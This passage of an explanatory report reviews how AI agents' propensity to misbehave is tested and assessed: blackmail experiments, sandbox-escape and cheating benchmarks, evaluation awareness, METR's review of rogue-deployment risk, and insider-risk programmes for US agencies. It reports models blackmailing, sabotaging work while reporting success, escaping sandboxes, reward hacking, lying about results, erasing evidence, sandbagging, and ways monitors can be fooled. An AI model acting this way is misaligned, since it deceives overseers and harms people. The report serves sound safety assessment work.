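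Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, according to an Anthropic summary quoted in *teaching claude why*, a post on the discussion site Tildes. Nobody had asked for blackmail or planted instructions to commit it, so the experiment simulated a threat from the AI itself. The model was also an insider, because the company in the experiment had given it access to the mailbox.

### Was it a fair test?

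The scenario was contrived, since few real inboxes hold both proof of an affair and news that the agent will be removed. A planner would be badly wrong to read "96 percent" as a forecast of how often models would do this in real use.

Test designers can also push a model towards misconduct by leaving it few other options. In a transcript that Kutasov and colleagues print from a retrained model, the model had no tools except email, and a colleague had already tried and failed to change the shutdown decision by honest persuasion. The designers had blocked most honest ways to prevent the shutdown, but the model could always accept it. The model listed five options, including raising concerns with management and accepting the shutdown, and chose to accept.

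The objection that the models were playing a role has the most evidence, some of it from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, probably from science fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scene was not named Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misconduct, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

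The behaviour is unsafe even though role play explains it, because an email that an agent sends in character still reaches its recipient. Something similar has since happened outside a test. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an agent running on OpenClaw, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) cite the case as a warning sign in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.

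Lynch also led the 2025 study, and in the follow-up the researchers respond to the criticism that the experiment was contrived. They deliberately search for failures and present these as early warnings that developers can measure and fix. They say that how worrying a result is depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way there. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it also means the blackmail rate can't be used as the likelihood in a risk formula.

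### How the blackmail rate fell to zero

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to the summary quoted on Tildes. How much that score means depends partly on how Anthropic achieved it.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

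Examples quite unlike the test, in which an AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, did as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on scenes like the test had raised the test score without a matching improvement elsewhere. The researchers warn that training directly on a test is therefore risky, because it hides a problem without removing much of it.

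Anthropic included test-like scenarios in the training of two released models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Two models can therefore have the same score on a well-known test and present different risks. A buyer should ask how a model does on tests that its developer did not train it to pass.

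### Propensity tests in late 2026

Newer tests mostly give models ordinary work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, a test built by Anthropic. Testers give an agent a routine task in a sandbox they have deliberately weakened, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they go on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models did.

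Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The rate was 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5, the model that uploaded a booby-trapped package during a test. Mythos 5.2 is a large improvement over Mythos 5, but it still used credentials or files it should not have in about one scenario in 32.

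The security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares models from different developers, in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. Most of the rates below come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

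| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so it is unclear whether it ranks above or below Gemini 4 Neon, but the gap between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra is too large for any plausible error to explain. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers. The large gaps in the table can help a planner choose between suppliers, even if none of the percentages would be the same in the planner's own office.

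### Chosen conditions

Small changes to a model's conditions can greatly change how often it acts against instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and found cheating in 33.0 percent of runs. NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs it audited from a hacking benchmark. The two studies used different models and methods, so neither figure can be treated as a general cheating rate.

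Kouremetis also tested whether telling the models not to cheat would stop them. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced cheating to 8.5 percent, about a quarter of the original rate. Eight models still passed by cheating, and a prohibition increased cheating in four models. Some agents stopped searching the web for answers and began probing the testing system instead.

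Other changes to an agent's surroundings may work better. O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe the sandbox's rules to the agent, give it a way to report weaknesses, and have software check its actions before they run. Simple measures like these reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 percent. An operator who adopts them will probably see less misconduct than the published Siren results imply, while one who gives an agent vague instructions and wide access may see more.

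The way testers search for failures also biases the rates. In one scene that Lynch and colleagues built, managers at an AI company have overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled the experiment in 11 of 20 runs while presenting it as a success. Ten other models never did so in 200 combined runs, and Kimi K2.6 took a covert step in one of 20. But the researchers had developed the scene partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They caution that another model's low rate may only mean that they did not find a version of the scene in which that model would have failed.

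### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that in 96 percent of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

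A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual because it thinks examiners are watching, or worse because it thinks the people in the scene are invented, so the test can understate or overstate the risk. Neither effect stood out in Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 where it did not, but 20 runs are too few to show whether suspicion changed its behavior.

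Researchers can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model said nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created a UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people outside the exercise. The model often decided that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models.

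Good behaviour is harder to interpret. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this setting, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible reasons are better training and a better ability to recognise tests, and the improvement would carry over to real use only if it came from training.

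Anthropic also uses tools that examine a model's internal workings to look for unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. In 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, these tools linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because nobody can correct the rate measured in tests without that estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

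The error could be large. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 960 of 1,000 runs and misbehaves in none of them, but does in 4 of the other 40. Its overall rate of misbehavior is 0.4 percent, but its rate when it suspects nothing, which may be closer to its rate in daily use, is 10 percent.

### Rare events and the rule of three

Tests are also too small to detect rare misconduct. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it gets through n tasks without misbehaving is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance at 5 percent:

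(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so after n independent trials with no events, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate, p, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 14% (the shortcut 3/n gives 15%) |
| 300 | 1% |
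| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

After 3,000 runs without a failure, a model's failure rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. A model with exactly that rate would pass all 3,000 tests about one time in 20. At the dental practice, which handles 50,000 messages a year, it would take about 50 harmful actions a year. To support the rate of one in 100,000 that the practice might hope for, testers would need about 300,000 runs without a failure, which is six years' worth of the practice's messages.

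The ten models that never sabotaged the experiment had only 20 runs each, or 200 in total. This puts an upper bound of 1.5 percent on their average rate of sabotage, but the bound for any one model is about 14 percent. The evidence is weaker still when a model suspects it is being tested. If a model passes 1,000 runs but suspects a test in all but 40 of them, the upper bound on its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test is 7.5 percent rather than 0.3 percent.

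The rule also fails when the runs are not independent. A hundred runs of one scene mostly show how the model handles that scene. Agents that share a record of their work can also copy one another, as Vaid (2026) found in experiments with about 20,000 agents (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). When agents knew that work passing the visible checks would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when there was no earlier work to look at. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A clean record from agents working alone is therefore weak evidence that they will behave well as a team.

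The dental practice can still use the rule on a small scale. It could give a copy of its agent 300 different fake bills over £500 and check that it leaves every one for the manager. If it does, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1 percent. At that rate, if the practice receives 60 such bills a year, the chance of at least one wrongful payment in a year could be as high as 45 percent.

### Estimating people and estimating models

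Planners who estimate the risk from human attackers have a long record of real attacks, which testers of AI agents mostly lack. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques to classify a year of attacks in which people used AI. The American telecommunications company Verizon included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches. These records leave out attacks that nobody noticed, but they describe real attackers with real targets, so planners don't have to wonder whether the attackers behaved differently because they suspected a test.

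Last year's frequencies in such records can mislead, because attackers drop a method once defenders block it and share the ones that work. A defender's risk also depends heavily on who is attacking, which averages hide. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past AI models' safeguards in its public competitions. About 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded, but roughly three-quarters of the people never succeeded.

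An agent that works alone and keeps no notes does not study the practice's defences between bills. Testers can also rerun it from the same starting point as often as their budget allows, which they can't do with a burglar. But its propensity to act against instructions can change suddenly when the supplier replaces the model. The change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 was an improvement, but another supplier's next replacement may not be. The practice should keep its 300 fake bills, add some new ones, and rerun the test whenever the model, the agent's instructions or its access changes.

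## Assessing risk when the AI is the suspect: METR's review of four developers

Propensity tests measure how often a model acts against its instructions, but the harm that follows also depends on what the model can do and what its surroundings allow. In early 2026 METR, the nonprofit that later helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, assessed all three factors at four companies that build leading models: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that these companies were using for their own work between 16 February and 16 March.

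METR asked whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". For example, an agent fixing code for an employee might start extra copies of a model on the company's computers and leave them running. The copies might do nothing destructive at first, but nobody would be supervising them.

### Why METR examined companies

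Developers usually publish a risk assessment for a single model when they release it. By then, staff may have been using the model for some time, and some models are never released. Tests of a model alone also can't show whether the model would get caught misbehaving, because that depends on the company's monitoring and the access it gives its agents. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an episode of a careers charity's podcast, points out that such tests leave out opportunity. METR therefore assessed each company over a set period and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company had a new product.

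Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while it works through a problem. The companies also shared non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI and how fast the AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with that company on what could be made public. The companies had no right to approve the final report.

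The companies did have other protections. Any of them could have left the pilot without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise their own non-public information. METR admits that it omitted some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The main conclusion is favourable to none of the four, so these terms probably didn't soften it much, but a buyer can't use the report to choose between the companies.

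### Means: what the agents could do

METR tested agents on four of its own benchmarks, two outside benchmarks, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents did best where they could easily check their progress. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could finish some software projects that would take human experts weeks, such as re-creating a complex program without seeing its source code.

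They did much worse at tasks that required judgement and gave little feedback. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four runs.

A more direct test used 32 strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at identifying which ones were effective. With only 32 items, a score of 50 percent is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about two-thirds, so the models may have had some ability to tell, but an agent that misjudged a third of its plans would soon be caught.

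METR concluded that an agent could take roughly as much computing power as the employee it worked for, run other agents on it and hide this from a casual check. Hiding it from an investigation would be much harder, because the agent's transcripts, the cloud records and the bills would all have to be consistent with each other.

### Motive: why an agent might do it

METR looked at what training rewards and at how agents had already behaved, and gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged scenarios like the blackmail experiment. Its evidence included the 44 incidents in its catalogue, which came from public reports, companies' private disclosures and METR's own tests. METR rated each incident for how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its task and how much it had done to hide this.

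Agents cheated most when a task was very hard. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried reward hacking in about 80 percent of attempts once METR had made the task hard enough. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of runs, compared with 7 percent for its predecessor. Developers report much lower rates of cheating in general, so the results on these two tasks are not typical.

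Cheating on a programming task is very different from running secret copies of a model, but a shortage of computing power could lead an agent from one to the other. Developers usually give an agent a limited budget, and an agent that runs out may fail its task. In one case, Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model, but the account for it had run out of credit. It reasoned that the scorer would check only the results, so it searched online for a free model and used that. An agent with the same habit inside an AI company might use spare computers without permission.

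The motive METR found plausible was to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after the report came out, they were trying to do well on a test, which fits this finding.

### Opportunity: what might have stopped it

Employees often give agents all their own permissions to avoid approving each step. The companies protected some assets better than others. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people had to approve access to a model's weights, according to 80,000 Hours. Google was planning a similar rule, and Meta had no publicly known one.

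METR reviewed how each company monitored its agents and found that the monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. David Rein, a METR researcher, also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model. He could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, and Anthropic fixed problems as he found them.

Rein had one large advantage over a real model because he could plan in private. The models METR studied had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and a monitor can read what they write. METR says monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they could have read his notes. This protection would disappear if developers built models that could plan at length without writing anything down.

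Rein thought that Anthropic could easily miss a single rogue action but would catch a misaligned model within days, or at most weeks, because the model would have to take many such actions. Repeated attempts, which usually help attackers, here help the defender. If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of flagging each action, and the chances are independent, it has about a 95 percent chance of flagging at least one of 60 actions. But the chances may not be independent, because a weakness in the monitor that hides one action may hide all the others.

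### A small rogue deployment, but not a robust one

METR concluded that agents at the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

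The reassuring half of the conclusion depends on the company investigating alerts. OpenAI's staff saw signs of its agents' message board in May and June 2026 and let the work continue, so the first board lasted about seven weeks. Those agents were not a rogue deployment in the full sense, because OpenAI had started them, but they showed that agents with poor strategic judgement can carry on for a long time if nobody follows up an alert.

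### Assessing an agent and assessing an outside attacker

Investigators of human crimes have long asked about means, motive and opportunity, which roughly match the elements of a successful attack in RAND's study: ability, willingness and a weakness to exploit. An assessor can ask the same questions about an AI but has to answer them in different ways.

| Question | An outside attacker | An AI agent inside a developer |
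|---|---|---|
| Means | Analysts infer them from people, time, money and past attacks | Testers give the model hard tasks and see how it does |
| Motive | Analysts consider what the attacker could gain and the risk of getting caught | Assessors study what training rewarded and how similar agents have behaved |
| Opportunity | Weaknesses that would let an outsider in | Access the agent already has, and gaps in monitoring |

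The evidence about an agent can be much better, because testers can rerun it many times and developers can examine its internal activity. In one case that 80,000 Hours recounts, a model cheated on a very hard puzzle and then erased the evidence. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity linked the erasure to avoiding detection.

If a model suspects that it is being tested, testers can misjudge its abilities as well as its propensity to misbehave. One model that had obtained an answer key deliberately submitted a less accurate answer, reasoning that a perfect score might reveal that it had cheated. A tester who relied on that score alone would not have known that the model had cheated or that it could have scored higher. A model trying to seem harmless could underperform in the same way.

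Anthropic also uses Claude to help investigate Claude models. When the company widened its search for break-ins by these models, an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million records, and Claude reviewed them. At one minute per record, a person working 1,800 hours a year would have needed about 85 years. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

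Claude's review did find the four known incidents again, and none of this means that Claude covered for itself. But a model with something to hide might produce the same clean result as an honest one. Developers can test a model by slipping known examples of misconduct into the records. A model that misses them is either incompetent or untrustworthy. If it flags them, that is some evidence that it would flag real cases too, though it may have recognised the examples as planted. In May 2026, companies were not yet running such tests on a large scale.

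Using another developer's model as the reviewer would also help. 80,000 Hours notes that AI companies avoid this because they have difficulty getting permission to use a rival's model for such work. Most other organisations don't have that problem. The dental practice could have one company's model pay its bills and another's check the payments, although the two might still miss some of the same problems.

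### METR's review of Anthropic's rating

Anthropic addressed a similar question in its August risk report, which covers models it had by 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model used only internally. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic thought the evidence might still support "very low".

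Much of Anthropic's argument depends on its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving signs the company would notice. If the claim is true, Anthropic's failure to find severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic also argues that it would probably stop most serious harm in time. It is less confident about a model with severe and general misalignment that nobody has noticed, and in that case considers itself only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe.

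Several of the arguments in this structure could fail at once. If a model can hide what it does, then clean test results, the good record of earlier models and monitors that raise no alarms all lose much of their value. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that capabilities and propensities may change suddenly as models grow.

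METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October 2026. METR agrees that the risk was probably low, but attributes this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It calls the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and is not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

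The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, without the access to models that METR had in the spring. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review, but it did neither, and its comments did not change their conclusions.

METR's doubts about the monitoring seem justified, since Anthropic had found in its own September tests that one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 break-in. The doubts about method also apply to more than one company. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that developers' training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment tests. Cotra helped lead the work on the Frontier Risk Report but wrote in a personal capacity.

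Anthropic has since let METR see much more. As 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the company announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

A developer can still withhold the evidence behind an outside review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell the models, but Cotra argues that outsiders should see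 enough evidence to judge for themselves.

### When a low rating expires

If a risk rating is low because a model lacks some ability, the rating applies only to models that lack it. Suppose keeping a rogue deployment hidden takes 50 independent decisions, and a mistake in any one would expose it. An agent that gets each decision right 95 percent of the time has about an 8 percent chance of keeping the deployment hidden. At 99 percent, the chance is about 61 percent. A modest improvement in reliability could turn an unlikely risk into a likely one, and developers are working hard to make their agents more reliable.

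Testers may not notice when this happens. Before Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities from the results. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had also become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models, according to ai.rud.is. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that measuring such abilities was becoming harder.

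METR's own spring assessment is out of date for the same reason. METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026, but by early December it did not appear to have published a second Frontier Risk Report. Its autumn reviews cover only Anthropic, so there is no comparable update for Google, Meta or OpenAI.

Developers sometimes tie a new assessment to a capability threshold, which is sensible in principle but works only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. This can be hard even for well-informed assessors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

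Events that anyone can observe make better triggers, and the right ones depend on why the rating was low.

| Reason for the low rating | What should trigger a reassessment |
|---|---|
| The agent isn't capable enough to do serious harm | A more capable model, or better tools for the existing one |
| The agent doesn't have the access it would need | Any new permission, account or connection |
| Monitoring would catch it in time | A newly discovered gap, or a model whose reasoning the monitor can't follow |
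| The agent has behaved well so far | A new kind of task, or a serious incident with the same model elsewhere |

Planners should therefore record the reason for each rating. Suppose the dental practice's agent can't raise its own daily payment limit. A new model makes little difference if the bank requires the manager's approval, but if the agent just can't navigate the bank's website, the supplier's next update may remove the protection.

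Developers should reassess risk before their staff start using a new model, since a rogue deployment could begin long before any customer sees it. Anthropic already has a review at that stage. Reassessing on a fixed date also helps catch changes that set off no other trigger, but it can't replace the other triggers. For example, Anthropic's two risk reports of 2026 cover periods that ended almost five months apart, and Mythos 5 arrived in between.

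## Applying insider-risk programmes to AI: the proposal for US government agencies

Government agencies vet people before trusting them with secrets, and keep checking them while they have access. In June 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, published a memo proposing that US agencies do the same for AI. In it, Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models now have the kind of access that made some human insiders so damaging, but that most of the rules on insiders still cover only people.

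### What AI can reach on US defence networks

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, grades its computing environments by how sensitive their contents are. At Impact Level 5, which holds the department's most sensitive unclassified data, staff may run AI agents they have built. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 handles information classified up to secret. Level 7 is for more restricted data. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would bring their AI to Levels 6 and 7.

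Much of the everyday use happens on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. By the time the memo came out, 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil. By September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher figure a day later, so officials may be counting users in different ways. The department also plans to put leading models on its top secret network and into its special access programmes, which are even more restricted.

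The memo adds that the National Security Agency reportedly uses AI models to search computer systems for exploitable weaknesses. This work gives the models information about where the defences are weak. Under US guidance on insiders, this kind of special understanding of an organisation is a form of access.

These figures show how common AI has become in the department, but they give little indication of how much damage any one system could do. Even on a secret network, a chatbot that summarises a document can see only that document, so it could do far less harm than an agent that can search the network and send messages. Neither the memo nor the department's announcement gives the number of agents with such wide permissions, which is the figure a risk assessor would most need.

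### Rules written for "a person"

Pistillo and colleagues point out that a 2017 defence law and the department's instruction on insider threats both refer to "a person", and that the security manual for defence contractors defines an insider as "personnel". An agency could therefore follow these rules fully without ever considering its AI agents.

Agencies can classify the harms an AI model might cause using the categories they already use for employees. A model that sent classified files to a journalist would be leaking them, and one that copied its own weights to an outside server might be stealing government property. If a model put secret information in the wrong place by mistake, security staff would call that a spill.

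Agencies have other security rules for software that also apply to AI, but these mostly check that a program is approved and that nobody has tampered with it. An agent can pass both checks and still misuse its access.

### What the memo recommends

Under the memo's proposal, agencies would test each model in the setting where they will use it, and try to provoke it into misusing its access. While the model is in use, they would monitor it continuously, report misaligned actions and block them promptly. They would also add controls to prevent harm even if a model got past the tests and monitoring, and strengthen these controls over time.

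Testing in the real setting is good advice because small changes in a model's conditions can greatly change how often it misbehaves. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in recommending it.

Under the memo's proposal, agencies would also define what conduct disqualifies a model from access, and have procedures for containing the model, revoking its permissions and reviewing the case. The memo doesn't include a definition, and writing one will be hard. If a single violation disqualified a model, agencies would soon have no models left, since even the best performer in Gray Swan's tests cheated in 0.8 percent of runs.

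Agencies don't punish employees severely for every security violation. In *Control & Computer Security*, a recorded conversation with Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, the retired FBI agent Steve Kelly says that most minor violations come from people trying to get their work done. Employees who fall for a test phishing email may have to take a short course, but Kelly has never heard of anyone losing their job over it. A programme for AI could also match its response to the seriousness of the violation. An agent that opened a file it didn't need might lose some permissions, while one that concealed what it had done might lose them all.

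### Is the risk "functionally indistinguishable"?

The memo calls the insider risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind, and its conclusion uses the same phrase to compare AI models themselves with human personnel. The claim mostly holds for the consequences of an incident. The memo lists four well-known kinds of damage by human insiders, and an AI agent with the right network access could do three of them: send secret reports to news outlets, pass counterintelligence to a foreign state, and lock a city out of its own network. It could not do the fourth, keeping classified papers at home and in a car.

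The claim does not hold for likelihood. Investigators have decades of cases showing how debts, grudges and foreign recruiters turn employees into insider threats. The evidence on AI comes largely from laboratory tests, which the memo warns may not predict behaviour in use. The causes also differ, since an agent's misconduct may come from its training or from being given an impossible task.

The memo's own recommendations heavily adapt the measures used for people. For example, a background interview becomes an adversarial test. This shows that the two risks are distinguishable, since otherwise an agency could replace "person" with "person or AI model" in its rules and run the same programme as before.

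*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares human and AI insiders more carefully. Martin used to run the British government centre that advised on protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer studies AI and security at the Alan Turing Institute. They define a human insider as someone who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways", and note that the definition also fits AI if "entity" replaces "person". The protective measures used for people are harder to apply to AI than the definition is. Martin and Mercer also admit that the evidence for many of these measures is limited even for people, so an agency that copies them for AI can't assume that the originals work.

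### Vetting before entry

Vetting a person for a US security clearance can mean checking their history back to the age of 18 and questioning their neighbours. AI has no direct equivalent of identity papers, criminal records or job histories, but Martin and Mercer suggest some analogies. A model card, in which a developer describes a model and its test results, resembles a CV. The main weakness of both is that someone with an interest in the outcome writes them. The place where a model was developed is a little like a person's nationality and education, and its training data is a little like the people someone has associated with.

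When Martin and Mercer wrote, AI systems had no equivalent of a criminal record, though they imagined that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep one. OpenAI's published incidents and METR's catalogue now provide a partial record. A person's record lasts for life, but a supplier may replace a model within months, so agencies would have to decide how much of an old model's record counts against its successor. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 behaved so differently in Anthropic's sandbox test that the older model's record would have been a poor guide to the newer one.

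Testing is the part of vetting that works better for AI than for people. Kelly says it would be highly unusual for an agency to pick an employee at random and tempt him to sell secrets, because it would normally need reasonable suspicion first. AI models do not have the constitutional rights that employees have. Shlegeris adds that one AI system does so much work that it resembles an employee who lives for a million years, so an organisation could justify spending a thousand person-years testing it. Some of that effort would be wasted if the model recognised the tests.

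Vetting alone isn't enough for human or AI insiders. Most known human insiders turned harmful after they joined. An AI system can also change, when its supplier updates it or when well-meaning staff keep adding to its instructions, a problem Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot". An upgraded system therefore needs the same scrutiny as a new one.

### Supervision

Supervision is the part of an insider-risk programme that carries over best to AI agents. Organisations already use software that flags unusual behaviour on their networks and blocks forbidden data transfers, and it can monitor an agent's account as well as an employee's. But the settings need to change, because opening 5,000 files at three in the morning looks suspicious for an employee but may be part of an agent's nightly work. Each agent also needs its own account, or its actions will appear in the records as those of the employee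 it works for.

Access tends to grow over time. People keep old permissions when they change jobs, and agents can gain more as staff connect new tools. Martin and Mercer note that an AI might persuade a manager to widen its access by claiming that it can't do its work otherwise. The claim may well be true, so the manager should ask what access the agent needs for that task and remove the extra access afterwards.

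Kelly recommends that the team that looks for insiders be somewhat independent of the rest of the security staff, much as companies separate auditors from the people they audit. The same reasoning applies to AI, because a team that depends on an agent to meet its deadlines has a reason to explain away alerts about that agent.

Supervision of people also relies on colleagues and on fear of punishment. Martin and Mercer suggest that AI models from different suppliers could check one another's work, as colleagues do. They thought that AI systems generally didn't interact with each other, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face have since disproved this. Fear of punishment has no obvious equivalent for AI agents, which have "no career and no fear of being fired", as SC Media puts it. Martin and Mercer would instead deter outsiders by convincing them that any attempt to recruit an organisation's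 AI will fail. That may help against hijacking, but it does nothing about an agent that causes harm without an outsider's involvement.

### Aftercare

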